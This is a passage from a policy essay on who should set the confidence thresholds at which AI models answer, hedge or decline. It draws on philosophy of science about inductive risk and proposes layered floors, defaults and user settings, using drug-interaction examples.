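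*The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off*, an Israeli study, estimates how many injuries an unnecessary earthquake alert would cause, using data on people who were hurt while responding to missile attacks but not by the missiles themselves. Earlier alerts leave more time to take cover but are more likely to be unnecessary. The estimated cost of injuries was much lower for early alerts than for delayed ones, and a survey found that the public also preferred early alerts. The study recommends considering a lower magnitude threshold.

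Israel's Home Front Command, which sends the alerts, has a reason to be more selective. It warns affected areas from magnitude 4.5 and the whole country from magnitude 6, according to The Media Line's *Earthquake Alerts To Begin at 4.5 Magnitude, Israel’s Home Front Command Says*. An officer said that every siren interrupts people's lives and affects them psychologically. The researchers' cost estimate covers injuries, while the officer also considered distress and disruption, and better forecasts would not resolve that difference.

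### Whether a threshold is a value judgement

Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, made this point about science in general in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We should demand much more confidence in the first, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

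The formula λ/(1+λ) expresses the same idea. The probability comes from evidence, but λ is a comparison of harms to people, which data about the model cannot provide. If Rudner is right, developers make a moral choice when they set a threshold, even if they describe it as a purely technical setting.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to people who know the stakes. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and how bad it is to be wrong about it depends on the decision. For example, people should be more confident that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals.

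An assistant that followed Jeffrey's reply would give every answer with a probability and never decline. The main advantage is that users, who often know the stakes when the assistant doesn't, could apply the right threshold to each question, as long as the probability is accurate and they respond to it sensibly.

Neither can be taken for granted. For example, about a fifth of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated at 100% were wrong, but a user who needs 95% certainty would accept every answer with that rating. The model's overconfidence would then determine what the user accepts, even though the decision is formally the user's.

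The evidence on how people use probabilities is mixed. Probabilities improved people's decisions about salting roads, but a confidence score didn't help them reject wrong answers to hard medical questions. The road-salting task suited Jeffrey's approach unusually well because the event was clearly defined, the probabilities were reliable, and people knew what each mistake would cost and had no other tasks.

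Jeffrey's approach of reporting probabilities is less practical in ordinary conversations. A reply about painkillers may contain twenty claims, and a number after each would make it hard to read. If the assistant shows probabilities only for the doubtful claims, it needs a threshold for what counts as doubtful. An agent that books flights also needs a threshold, because it can't stop to report a probability before every click. Jeffrey's approach can therefore reduce the number of decisions the assistant makes for the user, but the assistant will still have to make some.

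Rudner had also anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a version of Rudner's objection that is more practical for assistants. It argues that value judgements enter long before the final decision, when researchers choose methods and classify evidence. For example, between 1978 and 1990 three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A group that worries more about missing a cancer may reasonably count borderline cases as cancer, which makes dioxin look more dangerous in every later calculation.

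Developers make similar choices before a model reports any probability. They decide whether "yes, you can take them together" counts as right if it is true for most people but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. They also choose which subjects to check calibration on and how closely an answer must match the reference. If they mark borderline answers as right, the model will learn to report more confidence in them. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if users can find out how developers made these choices.

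### Weighing the candidates

Users have the strongest claim to set the thresholds when they alone bear the consequences. They know whether they are just curious or about to take a tablet, and whether they have anyone else to ask. But they rarely find out which answers were wrong, so they have little basis for adjusting the thresholds. They may also prefer a wrong answer to none, as the satisfaction ratings for declines suggest. That preference deserves some weight if they hold it knowingly, but much less if it exists because they haven't noticed the errors.

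A wrong answer can also harm someone other than the user, as when a parent asks about a child's medicine. Suppose that a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 for the user but a total penalty of 4 once we include the harm to somebody else. A user who considers only their own penalty would choose a threshold of 50%. With the usual assistant (200 of 1,000 answers wrong, d' = 1.5), that threshold would score about 307 points under the total penalty. The best threshold for the total penalty is 80%, which would score about 437.

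Imposing an 80% threshold on everybody also has a drawback, because it lowers the score for questions that affect only the user from about 649 to 573. Of these two thresholds, the higher one is better overall only if more than about 37% of questions put somebody else at risk. This favors stricter rules in particular subjects rather than for all questions.

Deployers often know the setting best. A pharmacy chain knows that most questions on its website are about medicines, and it can connect the user to a pharmacist, which makes declining less harmful. But a deployer whose income depends on people using the assistant loses money as soon as they leave over a decline, while a wrong answer may never be traced back to the deployer. This can lead it to set the threshold for answering too low. Fear of lawsuits can instead lead a deployer to hedge every answer.

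Developers control training, so they have the most influence over d', and raising it can reduce both kinds of error at once. They can also compare errors across many products, which a single deployer can't do. However, popular tests often reward guessing, and developers serve users with very different needs: a threshold that suits homework would be dangerous for drug doses. Developers are therefore better placed to provide accurate probabilities and adjustable settings than to choose one threshold for everyone.

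Regulators and professional bodies can represent people who aren't part of the conversation, such as the child in the example above. The usual objection is that they act too slowly. The weather service is a partial counterexample, since Brooks and Correia were struck by how quickly its warnings changed nationwide. But the service was changing its own practice, which is easier than writing rules for other organizations.

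Regulators could reduce the problem by setting penalties for wrong answers instead of cut-offs on a model's evidence, because the cut-offs have to change whenever the model becomes more accurate. A rule that treats the harm of a wrong answer about drug interactions as nine times the benefit of a right one would still make sense after ten model updates. Pharmacists' organizations could help choose that number, but they would have an interest in a higher penalty because it sends more people to pharmacists.

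Public deliberation could supply some of these values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. A similar panel could discuss how many needless hedges are worth accepting to prevent one wrong plain answer about medicines. The organizers would need to give examples as numbers of errors, because the experiment on warning systems by Ugarov and colleagues suggests that people often treat false alarm rates and miss rates as interchangeable. They would also need to repeat the exercise, since preferences may change once people have lived with the results. A panel can't consider every subject, so it could at most set penalties for a few broad categories.

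### Floors, defaults and user settings

The candidates have different strengths, so one solution is to divide the decision between them, as OpenAI's levels of authority already do for behaviour in general. The numbers in this example are only illustrations.

| Layer | Who sets it | What it controls | Example for drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | A regulator or professional body | The lowest threshold for plain answers in high-risk subjects | 90% (λ = 9) |
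| Default | The deployer, using the developer's tools | The threshold for people who don't change anything | 95% (λ = 19) on a pharmacy's website |
| User setting | The user | Any threshold at or above the floor | "Only answer if you're very sure", or a return to 90% |

The floor in this example applies only to plain answers. Somebody in pain at midnight could still ask for a best guess, but the assistant would have to hedge it. This respects the user's choice more than a compulsory decline would. But if users ignore hedges, a deployer could satisfy the rule without protecting anyone by adding "I'm not certain" to every doubtful answer. For the most dangerous questions, a second floor could require the assistant to decline.

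The effect of a floor depends on whether it applies to answers overall or to each one. If a regulator required 80% of delivered answers to be right, the usual assistant could comply without ever hedging or declining, because it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If the rule instead required each plain answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right, the assistant would hold back about 336 of the 1,000, and 93% of the rest would be right.

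To check the second rule, an auditor would have to look at answers close to the threshold, because an average over all answers can hide the weak ones. Of 400 answers with a stated confidence of about 80%, roughly 76% to 84% should be right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident and its real threshold is lower than the developer claims. The auditor would have to repeat this check for each important subject and after each major update.

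A floor that limits only wrong answers would also encourage overcaution. A regulator could require companies to report needless declines as well as wrong answers, or set a second limit on how many right answers an assistant may withhold. The second limit would have to account for the model's d'. If d' is low, the assistant may be unable to meet both limits, in which case it isn't good enough for that subject.

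Many users will probably never open the settings, so in practice the deployer would choose for them. An assistant could ask about the stakes when they matter ("Are you about to take this, or just curious?"), which would be more useful than a slider labelled 0 to 100. But asking too often would be another needless interruption, and people could learn to give whichever reply gets them an answer.

Defaults could also suit some people and not others. Occasional declines seemed to make self-rated experts more willing to take advice but had no clear effect on everyone else. Deployers could set different defaults for different groups, but a system that guesses who is an expert will sometimes guess wrong, and people who are confident in their expertise are not always competent.

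A scheme with several layers may make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If an assistant wrongly says that naproxen is safe with ibuprofen, the deployer can blame the developer's probabilities, the developer can blame the deployer's setting, and both can point out that the user chose "fewer warnings". Clear duties would help. The developer could be responsible for the accuracy of the probabilities, the deployer for the default and for testing it on its own users, and the public body for the floor. Records of the model version, the setting and the stated confidence would then show which part had failed. However, keeping these records creates a privacy risk because they contain sensitive questions.

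Floors are also hard to enforce on models that people download and run themselves. Users who dislike a floor can switch to a less cautious assistant, which may give them worse answers as well as fewer warnings. This limits how strict a floor can usefully be. Enforcement and switching are less of a problem in hospitals, pharmacies and banks, where the law can hold an identifiable company to the standard and users often haven't chosen the assistant.

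Finally, a deployer who would have chosen 95% may settle for 90% once a regulator has set that as the acceptable minimum. Publishing each assistant's missed and needless warnings by subject would put some pressure on companies to do better than the minimum. It would also let outsiders notice a change like the one in 2012 within months, instead of reconstructing it from years of records.
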